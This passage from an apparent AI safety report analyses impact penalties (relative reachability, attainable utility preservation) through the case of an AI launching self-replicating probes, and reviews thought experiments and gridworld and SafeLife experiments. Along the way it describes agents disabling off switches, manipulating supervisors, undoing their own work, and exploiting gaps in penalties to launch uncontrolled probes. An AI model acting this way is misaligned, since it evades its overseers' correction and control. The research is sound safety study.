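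The undiscounted score also depends on distance if the agent can only convert all three systems or none. Launching then removes no choice between systems, and the score is 0.125 × γᵀ. The table compares these cases, using a rollout discount factor of 0.99 for all the RR scores. A 0 means the score is too small to matter.

| Journey | AUP, one goal: untouched system | Discounted RR | Undiscounted RR | Undiscounted RR, all systems or none |
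|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 years, yearly steps | 0.845 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 years, yearly steps | 0.018 | 0.00004 | 0.75 | 0.000005 |
| 100,000 years, yearly steps | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 42 years, daily steps | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

AUP can also register the loss of control at launch if one of its goals concerns control directly. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which all the self-copying craft the agent has built still respond to the agent's commands. Launching independent probes makes the goal fail at the next step, so the score is at least 0.996, whatever the distance and however short the steps. Commanded probes and the inert probe score 0. The designer has to think of this goal in advance, but doesn't need to know anything about the systems the probes might reach.

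### Comparing with the starting state

Both measures also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty for every change since it was switched on, whatever the cause. This gives it a reason to prevent changes that people or natural processes would cause, and Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their example, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because nobody can restore eaten sushi.

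For a launcher, the expansion of the universe acts like the conveyor belt, carrying galaxies out of reach while the launcher waits. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, and that about three of them pass out of reach every year. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already too far away to reach, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

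Suppose the description of the world records whether each of these galaxies is untouched or converted, and the agent could send probes at almost the speed of light. After a year of doing nothing, it can no longer convert three galaxies that it could have converted at the start. Undiscounted RR scores this year of inaction at 0.875, the same as converting three star systems. After 18 years and 54 lost galaxies, the score is practically 1. With slower probes, the agent would still lose galaxies, but less often. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes could reach only a thousandth of the volume, and the agent would lose about one galaxy every 300 years.

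The agent can reduce this penalty by launching. Probes that leave in time and obey later orders preserve the choice between converting a galaxy and leaving it alone. If the probes travel slower than light, the launcher's radio orders could still reach a galaxy long after it was too late to send new probes there. However, Ord points out that nothing, including a signal, can return from more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region. The launcher could give orders to probes beyond that point but would never find out what they did.

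If a galaxy is about to slip out of reach, sending independent probes would leave it permanently converted, while doing nothing would leave it permanently untouched. RR gives these two outcomes the same score, so it provides no reason to hold back. An AUP agent with the goal of converting galaxies, by contrast, would have a reason to launch.

Ord sees little need to hurry. A delay of a million years loses only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and he thinks even a tiny improvement in safety would be worth a year's delay. The urgency comes from RR, which gives the first three losses a score of 0.875 even though billions of galaxies remain. Discounting removes the urgency, because the galaxies being lost are so far away that being able to convert them has almost no value.

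Ord's figures also assume that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, keeps a constant density. Recent measurements mildly disagree with that assumption (Turyshev 2026, *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*). If the expansion stopped accelerating, fewer galaxies might be lost, or none.

An agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop another country from launching independent probes, and many people might welcome that. But it would have the same kind of reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi.

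### Comparing with never having acted

If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent receives no penalty for galaxies that drift away by themselves, because they drift away in that world too. But it receives a penalty for its own launch at every step for as long as the two worlds differ.

This makes distance much less of an obstacle. Take the AUP goal of keeping one system untouched, and divide each penalty by the goal's value before the launch. The penalty at each step grows as the probes approach and stays at 1 after they arrive. With a discount factor of 0.996, all the penalties together are worth

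γᵀ × (T + 250)

This total is about 247 for the nearest star, compared with 0.845 for a single penalty. It is about 23 for a system 1,000 years away, compared with 0.018. At the default weight of 0.67, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for launching would not send independent probes to any system less than about 1,800 years away, but with a single penalty it would send them to all of these systems.

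These totals assume that the agent keeps running and receiving penalties after the launch. If the launch ends the episode, as finishing the task does in several of the gridworlds, the agent receives none of the later penalties.

The agent would also need to simulate centuries of a world without itself. Lindner and colleagues warn that small disturbances can make two such worlds completely different, whatever the probes do.

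Repeated penalties also create a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline. In their example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It then puts the vase back and lets it break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

If an AUP goal is to control converted systems, the fleet gets closer to its targets every year, while the simulated agent has yet to launch anything. After t years of flight, the gain is γ⁻ᵗ − 1 as a fraction of what the simulated agent could attain. This is 0.004 after one year, about 0.18 after 42 and about 54 after 1,000. If the probes obey commands, the agent could collect its reward for launching and then recall them to stop the penalties. Under undiscounted RR, the fleet scores 0 while it remains under control, so the agent has no penalty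 to offset.

Recalling the fleet could be what people want. Vika gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it on the way out. The open door is only a means to the shopping, so the agent should undo it, but it shouldn't undo the rescue of a vase when the rescue was its task. Similarly, a launcher whose job is to photograph one star system should stop the probes from copying themselves once it has the pictures, but a recall would defeat the purpose if its job is to settle the system.

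Naiff and Goel argue that undoing a change soon after making it is usually fairly harmless, but that undoing it much later can cause severe harm, because people may have made plans that depend on the change. For example, recalling a fleet of probes in its first year wastes some fuel, but dismantling its factories after people have settled around them could kill the settlers.

Vika proposes keeping this baseline but rewarding the agent for as long as its task remains done, instead of once. The photographer would keep its reward as long as it had the pictures, so it could stop the copying without losing any reward, but the settler would lose its reward by recalling the fleet. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent unwanted offsetting might also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Continuing rewards would also give the agent a new reason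 to avoid being switched off, since it would keep earning them after finishing its job.

### Comparing with skipping the latest action

Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The launcher receives its penalty once, when it launches the probes. After that, the probes' journey is part of the baseline, so recalling them does not reduce the penalty.

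The drawback is that a recall now counts as a new impact. Suppose a launcher can convert either all three systems or none, its probes convert them unless told to stop, and the calculation ignores delay. With an inaction rollout, the launch gets an RR score of 0.125. If the launcher has no other craft and later orders the probes to destroy themselves, it can no longer reach the 2 outcomes in which the systems are converted, so the order scores another 0.125. The launcher is therefore penalised twice if it recalls the probes, but only once if it lets them continue. If it could build another fleet, RR would give the order a score of 0, but AUP could still penalise the launcher for making it easier to keep the systems untouched.

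Daniel Filan describes the same problem with a nuclear power plant. An AI agent has built most of the plant, which will soon start running, but has not yet added the safety features. If the agent stops work now, the plant will release dangerous radiation. Adding the safety features prevents this, but the agent receives a penalty because the future then differs greatly from what would happen if it did nothing. The agent should have planned the safety features before it started, but it might discover the need for them only halfway through. A launcher that finds a fault in its probes after they have left faces the same penalty for correcting it.

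The problem remains even with perfect foresight. Vika imagines a car that accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The inaction rollout penalises the car for the collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. By the time the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so braking may bring a further penalty. A launcher that had always planned to stop its probes would likewise be penalised for the conversion at launch and have no incentive to carry out the plan.

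Once independent probes have left, further launches to the same systems also receive almost no penalty. Those systems will be converted anyway, so a second wave takes nothing more away unless it arrives sooner. The same applies if somebody else is going to launch. If a rival that nobody can stop will send identical probes to the nearest star next year, an agent that launches now brings the conversion forward by only one year. Its AUP score for the untouched system is then about 0.02, compared with 0.845 without the rival. Using a baseline in which the agent never acted wouldn't raise the score, because the rival launches in that world too.

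Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to filter out effects that the agent doesn't cause, which is reasonable for a single agent. But if two launchers each expect the other to go ahead, each can treat the loss of the star system as something that would happen anyway.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, which will crash if it stops steering. The car receives no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, a commanded fleet might need constant supervision to stop it from copying itself without limit. The launcher could then convert several systems without a penalty if the unsupervised fleet would have converted them too.

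Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed period and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. If the period is 50 years, a launcher could send probes towards the nearest star, recall them in time, and get credit for the recall. But damage that the probes did after the fiftieth year could still be left out of the comparison, so sending them to a star 60 years away might be enough to avoid the penalty.

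## What published thought experiments suggest

The closest published case to a probe launch involves living beings instead of machines, but it also has the problem of launching first and giving orders later.

### A species that might spread through the galaxy

The case comes from a 2018 exchange between Daniel Filan and Turner in the comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Filan said that AUP seemed to advance the state of the art, but he objected that it judges each action separately, so an agent gets no credit for a later action that cancels the effect of an earlier one. Turner asked for a good low-impact plan that this would rule out.

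Filan imagined an agent that has to start an intelligent species on a single new planet. If the agent creates the species and then does nothing, the species will spread to many other planets. If the agent gives them a stern talk, they will realise that staying at home is a good idea. Filan thought the agent should do both, and argued that a plan can be safe as a whole even if stopping halfway would be unsafe.

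The model world illustrates how large the penalty could be. Suppose the species would convert all three star systems without the talk, while the talk keeps all 16 outcomes open. This original calculation runs the inaction rollout until the species has spread and ignores delay. Under random-goal AUP, creating the species scores 0.29, the same as an independent launch, and the talk scores another 0.41 because it saves options that would otherwise disappear. Under RR, creating the species scores 0.875 and the talk scores 0. But the whole plan would score 0 under either measure if the agent compared it with doing nothing from beginning to end.

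Turner asked why the agent couldn't design a species that wouldn't spread. Filan replied that this might be impossible, and that a good measure should also work in worlds where it is. He added the conditions that the new beings had to be essentially human and that the agent couldn't program their DNA in advance. Turner questioned the second condition and suggested making humans who would predictably decide not to colonise the galaxy. Filan doubted that the design would leave enough freedom to make them both human-like and docile enough.

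Turner also said that the agent probably shouldn't create such a species at all, because making sentient life with even slightly different morals is risky. Filan then suggested a similar task without that difficulty, building a powerful AI system that needs continuing but undemanding supervision.

This stemmed from a disagreement between Turner and Filan about what a measure has to allow. Turner thought it was enough if the agent could reach each goal in some low-impact way. A designer could start with a tiny impact budget and raise it gradually, so the first plan to succeed would have little unnecessary impact. Filan wanted to be convinced that a substitute would exist whenever the original plan did.

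For probes, Turner's answer amounts to building in the restraint before launch. A probe that waits for permission before copying itself does not have to be persuaded to hold back. Engineers write a simple probe's program, so Filan's condition about DNA hardly applies to it. The condition matters more if the probe has to be intelligent enough to mine materials and repair itself in unknown systems for thousands of years, since its makers might be unable to predict its decisions.

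Turner also argued that judging each action separately guards against harm from an unexpected shutdown, since the species would spread if somebody switched off the agent before it gave the talk.

Filan's position is stronger once an accident has happened. He wanted a measure to keep the world close to normal, whereas AUP compares each action with what would happen without it. After an accidental launch, what would happen without any further action already includes the probes. Filan objected that AUP preserves such errors instead of correcting them. Turner preferred the agent to stop and let people clean up, because the faulty predictions behind the first mistake could also spoil the agent's repair. That is sensible for most accidents, but people may be unable to clean up after independent probes.

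In a discussion of Turner's requirements for impact measures, another commenter described a machine that more closely resembles a probe. Without giving anything up, an agent creates a sub-agent that spreads through the universe while cancelling every effect the measure would register. The sub-agent takes only resources that would otherwise go to waste, for example by reaching distant stars before anyone else and capturing some of their output. Turner replied that this would still change what an agent with an arbitrary goal could achieve. The commenter answered that the sub-agent would give anyone it hindered exactly enough compensation. Independent probes running a fixed program couldn't do that, but a more capable machine might.

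### Filan's test cases

In 2019, Filan published 14 test cases for impact measures and, for most of them, described how he thought a low-impact system should behave. None involves a probe launch, but a few are similar enough to use as a check on the scores calculated so far.

In the Coercing Impact case, an agent would do best by having nanobots eat the world, but it would do nearly as well by making a tasty sandwich. It can make the sandwich, release the nanobots, or persuade people to build them. Filan wants it to make the sandwich, and as far as he knew, every published method would lead it to do so.

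Filan's test is easy because the harmless option earns almost as much reward as the harmful one. Suppose independent probes replace the nanobots and earn a reward of 1, while the sandwich earns 0.99. With random goals and the default weight, AUP's penalty for the launch is 0.20 in the model world, so the agent makes the sandwich. If the home contains ten yes-or-no facts instead of one, the penalty falls to about 0.0006 and the agent launches the probes. Passing the test therefore doesn't guarantee that AUP would stop a launch, even when the agent has a good alternative.

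A measure that ignored everything people do would have a different weakness, because it wouldn't penalize the agent for persuading them to launch the probes. With an inaction rollout, the agent's prediction includes how people respond to what it says. If they are certain to launch the probes, and wouldn't have otherwise, persuasion scores the same as launching.

In the reverse case, Supervisor Manipulation, an agent works out that its supervisor will probably order something drastic the next day, such as a new ice age. It could avoid the penalty by manipulating the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. An agent that expects an order to launch probes could do the same.

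Filan thinks the right behaviour depends on whether the designers trust the supervisor more than the measure. If the order is a compromise among everyone it affects, he is nearly certain that the agent shouldn't manipulate anyone. One of his examples is terraforming a planet for a large group of settlers, which is similar to a probe launch that people want. He judged that every published method would fail this test without additions.

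An action's score can depend heavily on how the world is described. In the Chaotic Weather thought experiment, a system has to cool a data centre. Because weather is chaotic, ordinary cooling eventually moves practically every air molecule, and so does starting an ice age. A measure that tracks individual molecules gives both the same score, but one that tracks regional averages can score them differently.

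A measure that tracks only totals can also miss damage. In Filan's hurricane case, the system can steer hurricanes into industrial countries without increasing the number of hurricanes, so counting them would not reveal the damage. Similarly, a probe launch would barely change the total mass of each star system, because the probes build their copies from material already there. The description of each star system therefore has to include the form its material takes.

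The list doesn't test whether a vastly larger effect receives a vastly larger penalty, which matters for probes. One case, with two vases, checks that breaking the second adds to the penalty, and RR passes it. But none of the cases would show that RR's score levels off.

### When every action receives the maximum penalty

Filan based the weather cases on an article about low-impact AI on Arbital, a website of essays about AI alignment. The article makes a more general argument. Suppose a measure counts how many things in the universe an action affects. Even twitching a thumb moves atoms, whose gravity eventually has a minute effect on the other side of the galaxy. Every action therefore affects everything and receives the same maximum penalty, M. An agent with penalty weight λ prefers action a to action b when

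r(a) − λM > r(b) − λM

where r is the task reward. The two penalties cancel, so the agent simply chooses the action with the higher reward, as if it had no penalty at all.

According to the article, this failure might appear only after testing. A weak system may use a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty works. A more capable system may have a more accurate model, in which everything affects everything, and by then it may be too intelligent for people to shut down.

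RR has a milder form of this problem. At a penalty weight of 60, an agent that has already settled ten facts permanently would receive an extra penalty of only about 0.06 for converting a billion star systems. AUP avoids the problem in the form Arbital describes, because twitching a thumb barely changes how well an agent can pursue most goals.

One possible repair is to count only effects the agent can foresee. The article's objection is that this might let an agent release poison as long as it didn't know who would be harmed. Similarly, a launcher might know that its probes would convert thousands of systems without being able to predict which ones.

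Another Arbital thought experiment involves self-replicating machines. If people ask an AI to paint all cars pink, they want the owners to notice, so a designer might exempt any consequence of the finished job from the penalty. But the AI could use pink nanomachines that keep copying themselves, and the exemption would cover those copies too.

The article suggests exempting only consequences that would follow from most ways of doing the job. Under this rule, a launcher whose job was to photograph a star system would still receive a penalty for converting it, because most ways of photographing it don't require that. If its job was to settle the system, the exemption might cover the conversion. The article leaves open whether such a rule can be stated precisely without bringing in human values.

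As a precaution, it proposes giving every nanomachine a self-destruct signal, so that people can abandon the job halfway with little lasting effect. Probes that respond to commands would have much the same safeguard.

A badly chosen penalty could give an AI a reason to launch probes. Arbital describes an AI that must keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Such an AI might spread across galaxies to hold everything in place.

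### Comparing with a world where the AI never ran

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring changes in the world instead of changes in what the agent can do. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that she thinks their paper was the first to compare an agent's effects with what would happen if the agent were inactive.

In their proposal, the signal that switches on the AI passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare two possibilities: X, in which the signal arrives, and ¬X, in which it doesn't and the AI never runs. The AI maximises

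U = u − μR

where u is how well it does its task, R is the difference between the two possible worlds, and μ is the penalty weight.

One way to calculate R is to describe the world with millions or billions of varied measurements. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. If V is one complete set of values for these measurements, then

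R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

This is the largest change in the probability of any complete set of values.

A departing probe would have practically no effect on measurements such as Io's rotation or the air pressure in Dhaka. If none of the measurements concerned other star systems, independent probes would score about the same as an inert probe of the same size. If the measurements included the future condition of those systems, and everything else were predictable, a launch certain to succeed would give an R of 1, whether the probes converted one system or a billion. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted R to have no upper limit, but this version can't exceed 1.

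R can also become very small. Suppose the designers add 30 measurements that behave like independent coin tosses. No complete set of values then has a probability above about one in a billion, so R for the launch can't exceed that. The designers would have to increase the penalty weight about a billionfold to compensate, even though the probes would do the same thing. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could also work, but they don't develop one.

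Another of their methods measures how easily the AI's existence could be detected later. An ideal reasoner would draw a random sample from all the information in a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years after the switch-on. The smaller the sample it would need to tell that the AI had run, the greater the AI's impact.

This method does account for how many systems the probes convert. If they have converted k systems, a random sample of roughly 1/k of all systems would probably include one of them. Converting a billion systems would therefore make the AI about a billion times easier to detect than converting one.

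However, the date of the slice is hard to choose. If the probes need 42 years to reach even the nearest star, a slice at 50 years would miss nearly everything they do. A slice millions of years later would include much more, but the AI would have to predict the galaxy's future that far ahead, both with and without itself.

In an online discussion of this idea, a reader suggested that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong answered that it would also have to deal with light that had already left the area carrying evidence of what it had done. Launching independent probes would be even harder to hide, because the AI would have to find and reverse the work of machines it couldn't call back.

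Even an inert probe might have a high impact score under these methods if people knew that an AI had launched it. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of an AI doing anything at all could influence economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. Any penalty weight low enough to let the AI do something useful might then also let it do something dangerous.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting the contents of the AI's messages from the penalty so that it can do useful work. If people asked the AI for a probe design, then built and launched the probe, the exemption would cover the consequences of the launch, even if they had not understood the design. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous.

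They also suggest that an AI might derive general rules of low impact for a situation in which a second AI is switched off, and then apply them when the second AI is on. One of their examples is "don't fill the universe with self-replicating probes". But a rule that works while the second AI is off can fail when it is on. For example, a rule might lead to nothing happening while the second AI is off but to a nuclear war when it is on. They know of no easy way to exclude such artificial rules.

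### Whether a measure can ignore human values

In his 2018 post, Turner credits AUP with needing no information about human preferences and no particular description of the world. He objected that RR needs both a sensible description of the world and a way to measure the distance between states. If Turner is right, designers could prevent catastrophes without first working out what people value, because the agent could recognise that an effect was big without having to judge whether it was bad.

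Rohin Shah replied that it is hard for a measure to be independent of values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. If a task is worth at most 1, a penalty of 1.01 on every choice except doing nothing meets the first two requirements, but the AI never acts. Shah also imagined a world where people cared intensely about being better than machines at the board game Go. Building the program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe there, but there would be no reason to expect a measure with no information about values to flag it.

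Turner answered that people could still have beaten the program by switching it off. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and he challenged critics to describe a terrible outcome with low objective impact.

*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a list Turner compiled of possible objections to this kind of work, includes a response from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He expects things to go wrong gradually, as AI speeds up change and people lose control of events. He asked in what sense such an outcome has a higher objective impact than the changes people want AI to help bring about.

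Krakovna has come to agree with Shah. On AXRP, she mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they would if it were special in some way. She wasn't sure how much she liked the example, but thought the general point was probably right.

Krakovna gave an example closer to a launch in her comments on *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent should leave a shutdown button alone if it is a signal from a supervisor, but disable it if it is merely an obstacle. A penalty on every gain in ability applies equally in both cases. Similarly, a rocket might be unable to leave because mission control has ordered a halt or because a clamp has jammed.

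The disagreement is clearest for two identical launches of independent probes. In one, people have decided after long debate to settle the three star systems. In the other, a software fault launches the probes, although almost everyone wanted the systems left alone. Both launches have the same physical results, so RR with equal weights gives each 0.875 and random-goal AUP gives each 0.29.

Relative reachability can score a wanted launch and an accidental one differently if its weights are based on people's values. If the people who want settlement give 90% of the weight to outcomes in which all three systems are converted, the launch they want gets a penalty of only 0.1. The accidental launch can still get a penalty of 0.99 under the weights of people who want the systems left alone.

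Turner could accept that a value-neutral measure would block both launches. When Filan raised a natural disaster that threatened humanity, Turner said stopping it wasn't a job for a low-impact agent. He thought such an agent would be more useful as a technical adviser. People who wanted to launch probes could likewise do so without the agent, and Ord's figures suggest they would lose little by waiting.

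But a value-neutral measure may also fail to penalize an unwanted launch if RR's description or AUP's auxiliary goals leave out remote systems. Deciding whether to include them is a judgement about what matters. Turner's original version of AUP avoids this choice, but only by including far more goals than a practical system could check. For probe launches, this supports Shah and Krakovna's position.

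Turner's later account also makes impact depend on someone's goals. *Deducing Impact*, a puzzle in his essay series on impact, contrasts the Sun exploding and devastating Earth with an alien relaxing while a distant star explodes. The explosions may be physically similar, but only the Sun's is a disaster for the beings involved. If probes converted a remote star system, that could be a disaster for people who hoped to live there and hardly matter to anyone else.

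Krakovna tentatively suggested that a separate side-effect penalty could be useful even if designers have to teach an AI what people value anyway, because it could make the AI's reward easier for people to understand. For example, they might be able to check whether the reward gives any weight to distant star systems before letting the AI launch anything.

### How much a thought experiment can prove

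If AUP gives a penalty of 0 to an unwanted launch in some possible world, that single counterexample disproves the claim that AUP penalises every catastrophe, whether or not anyone can build the probes. Filan defended test cases partly because they require few assumptions about real environments. He expects a measure that gives the wrong answer in a simple case to cause trouble in cases too complicated to picture.

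Failing to find a counterexample proves much less than finding one. Shah told Turner that he wouldn't be reassured just because nobody could think of a scenario in which AUP went wrong. He wanted either an argument covering all possible cases or a reason to think that the concept AUP failed to capture didn't matter.

Working through these cases by hand also makes mistakes easy. While preparing to interview Krakovna, Filan realized he had been completely wrong about what RR would do in one of his own examples, because he had overlooked part of the definition. He also rejected a reader's suggestion that measures comparing each action with skipping it would pass the Supervisor Manipulation test, then decided that his reply was wrong. He and Krakovna both find that they make fewer errors when they run code.

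Thought experiments can't establish how a trained system will behave. A real agent launching probes might misjudge what they would do or, as Turner has warned, learn to pursue something other than its reward. Researchers have to train and test systems to find out how often such failures occur.

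## What experiments in simulated worlds show

Nobody has launched a self-replicating probe, so the scores cannot be checked against a real launch. The nearest evidence comes from simulated worlds, where researchers have trained agents with RR or AUP and recorded what they did. An independent launch is irreversible, takes effect after a long delay, involves replication, and leaves the launcher unable to control the probes. The experiments reproduce some of these features on a small scale. The figures for probe launches are again this report's own calculations.

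### Sushi, a vase, a box and an off switch

Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability, RR and attainable utility in four small grid worlds. They varied the baseline, the discounting, and whether the penalty counted only losses or gains as well. Each result is an average over 20 training runs with different random seeds. They also kept a performance score hidden from the agent, which was 1 for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for the unsafe behaviour.

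The sushi world tests for interference. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes equally long whether or not the agent removes a customer's sushi from the conveyor belt. With the starting state as the baseline, RR and AUP agents removed the sushi. With the other baselines, they almost always left it alone. Agents with the unreachability penalty left the sushi alone even with the starting state as the baseline, but only because they could never return to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect what they did.

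The vase world tests for offsetting. When the baseline was never having acted, agents with discounted relative reachability (RR) collected the reward of 50 for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt. Agents with undiscounted RR didn't do this if the measure counted only losses, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so had no penalty to offset. No measure led to offsetting when the baseline was skipping the latest action.

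In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side. Unreachability agents took the short path under every baseline, while RR and AUP agents took the longer one. Of the four worlds, only this one tests whether a larger irreversible effect gets a larger penalty, and it only requires the scores to be in the right order. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1, so if the longer path takes two extra steps, a difference of 0.07 between the scores is enough at a penalty weight of 30. RR would pass the same kind of test comparing breaking a vase with launching a probe, which it scores at 0.5 and 0.875 in the model world, but that gap is too small for safe tuning.

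In the off-switch world, the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables the switch. RR and AUP agents left the switch alone only when the measure counted gains as well as losses. That result used a baseline in which the agent had never acted, and Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over to another test world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

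These worlds contain irreversible changes and delays of a few steps. Nothing in them replicates, and the agent never builds anything it could lose control of.

The agents' training would also be hard to repeat with probes. The researchers tried eight penalty weights and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, which meant letting agents cause the accidents to see which weight prevented them. The agents started without knowing how to get from one state to another and learned by moving around for 10,000 episodes per training run. An agent that learned this way could tell an inert probe from independent probes only by launching both and finding out what it could still do afterwards.

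### Five worlds for attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also used small grids. Their five worlds test whether an agent pushes a crate into a corner, bumps into a person, disables its off switch, puts a rescued vase back on a belt, or stops a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earns 1 point for completing its task, and a hidden performance score drops by 2 points if the agent causes the side effect.

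One version of the AUP agent learned entirely from experience. In each of 50 trials, it received 30 new random auxiliary goals and trained for 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. The other AUP agents used what the first agent had learned about those goals, but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
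| AUP with an inaction rollout | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP learning from experience, no rollout | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| RR | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
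| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability (RR) did worse than the full version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), but the two ran with different settings. RR used discounting, counted only losses, and compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. It failed in the off-switch world and the vase world. AUP also failed in the off-switch world when it counted only losses, and in the vase world when it used RR's baseline. Turner and colleagues therefore expect that RR would pass all five tests if it counted gains as well as losses and compared each action with skipping it.

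Krakovna and colleagues' results support this. The RR agent left the off switch alone when the penalty counted gains in reachability, and it left the vase alone when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. Neither study combined these two settings in the off-switch world. Even if an RR agent passed that test, RR's score for a probe launch would level off. Each of these worlds contains only one kind of side effect, so the experiments couldn't reveal that problem.

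The off-switch world comes closest to testing a loss of control, but it tests only control of the agent itself. An agent could learn to accept shutdown and still launch independent probes.

In the crate world, AUP needed only five random goals to prevent a side effect. Turner later put the number for the gridworlds at over a dozen, and listed how many a designer needs, and why AUP works at all, as open questions. Both numbers may be small only because goals in a tiny grid are so closely linked.

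Turner also tested a version of AUP without the absolute value, using 20 random goals. This version penalises a gain in average attainable utility but rewards a loss. It led to the same behaviour as ordinary AUP in the gridworlds. In the model world, however, an independent launch lowers average attainable utility by about 0.27, so ordinary AUP would penalise the launch in proportion to that loss, while the altered version would give a bonus of the same size. An agent can therefore behave well in these gridworlds with a formula that would encourage it to launch.

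### Patterns that grow and spread

These experiments come closest to replication in SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, the number of living neighbours determines whether a cell comes to life, dies or stays as it is. Simple starting patterns can develop in complicated ways without anyone directing them. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around the grid creating and destroying cells.

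Some SafeLife levels stay still unless the agent disturbs them. Others contain spawners, which keep producing new living cells. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that an agent in a changing level also has to learn which changes it caused. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced the suite, judged that RR and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

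In 2020, Turner and colleagues published a test of attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a simulated world with billions of states. They did not include relative reachability, which compares every pair of states and would need at least a billion billion comparisons in SafeLife.

In this study, the agent learned its only auxiliary goal from random exploration. It then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal, and 3.9 million steps training on its task with the penalty. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added 4 to the side-effect total.

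The table compares the AUP agent with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. In three tasks, the agents earn reward for creating grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth they earn reward for removing red cells.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, still level | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells, still level | About 75% | Similar |
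| Create cells, still level with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, level with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The result with spawners is the most relevant to probes. The AUP agent did less than half the damage, earned more reward, and finished in about two thirds of the time. Another agent, which was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state, usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. That simpler penalty had prevented more damage than AUP in two of the still levels, but AUP did better when the world also changed by itself, as a galaxy does.

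But the spawners are part of the level, and the agent doesn't build or release them. The task tests whether the agent can work among growing patterns without damaging the green ones. An experiment closer to a probe launch would let the agent release a pattern that kept filling the grid after the agent left, and would compare the penalty for that with the penalty for a small disturbance. Turner and colleagues report how much damage the trained agents did, but not how the penalty changed with the amount of damage.

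Damage in SafeLife can be irreversible, and episodes last several hundred steps, which leaves time for delayed effects. After the agent disturbs a pattern, the pattern keeps changing without further direction, which is a mild form of losing control. However, the grid is finite, so nothing can spread without limit.

The agent learned its task faster once the AUP penalty applied. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide it towards useful behaviour, so part of AUP's success may not come from avoiding side effects. They don't know why one learned goal worked so well. A random goal that used the observations directly, without the learned compression, halved the damage in the level with spawners but made little difference in most other levels.

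Adding more auxiliary goals didn't help. In the easiest task, the agent's average reward fell from 30.9 with one auxiliary goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. Raising the penalty weight reduced side effects but also lowered reward. At the default weight of 0.1, the agent kept 98% of the reward and its side-effect score was 2.19, compared with 4.25 without a penalty. A weight of 0.5 lowered the score to 0.99, but reward fell to 12.1. At a weight of 5, the agent stopped moving and so did no damage.

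Discounting would shrink the penalty for effects at interstellar distances. The SafeLife study used a discount factor of 0.97, which Turner and colleagues chose for episodes of a few hundred steps. Suppose the single auxiliary goal gives 1 for every year in which the nearest star system is untouched, and independent probes arrive after 42 years. With the study's formula and default weight, the penalty would be 0.93, slightly too small to stop a launch worth 1. If the probes took 1,000 years to arrive, the penalty would be practically 0.

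Turner and colleagues warn developers against relying blindly on even a well-tested side-effect penalty.

### Overseers in place of auxiliary goals

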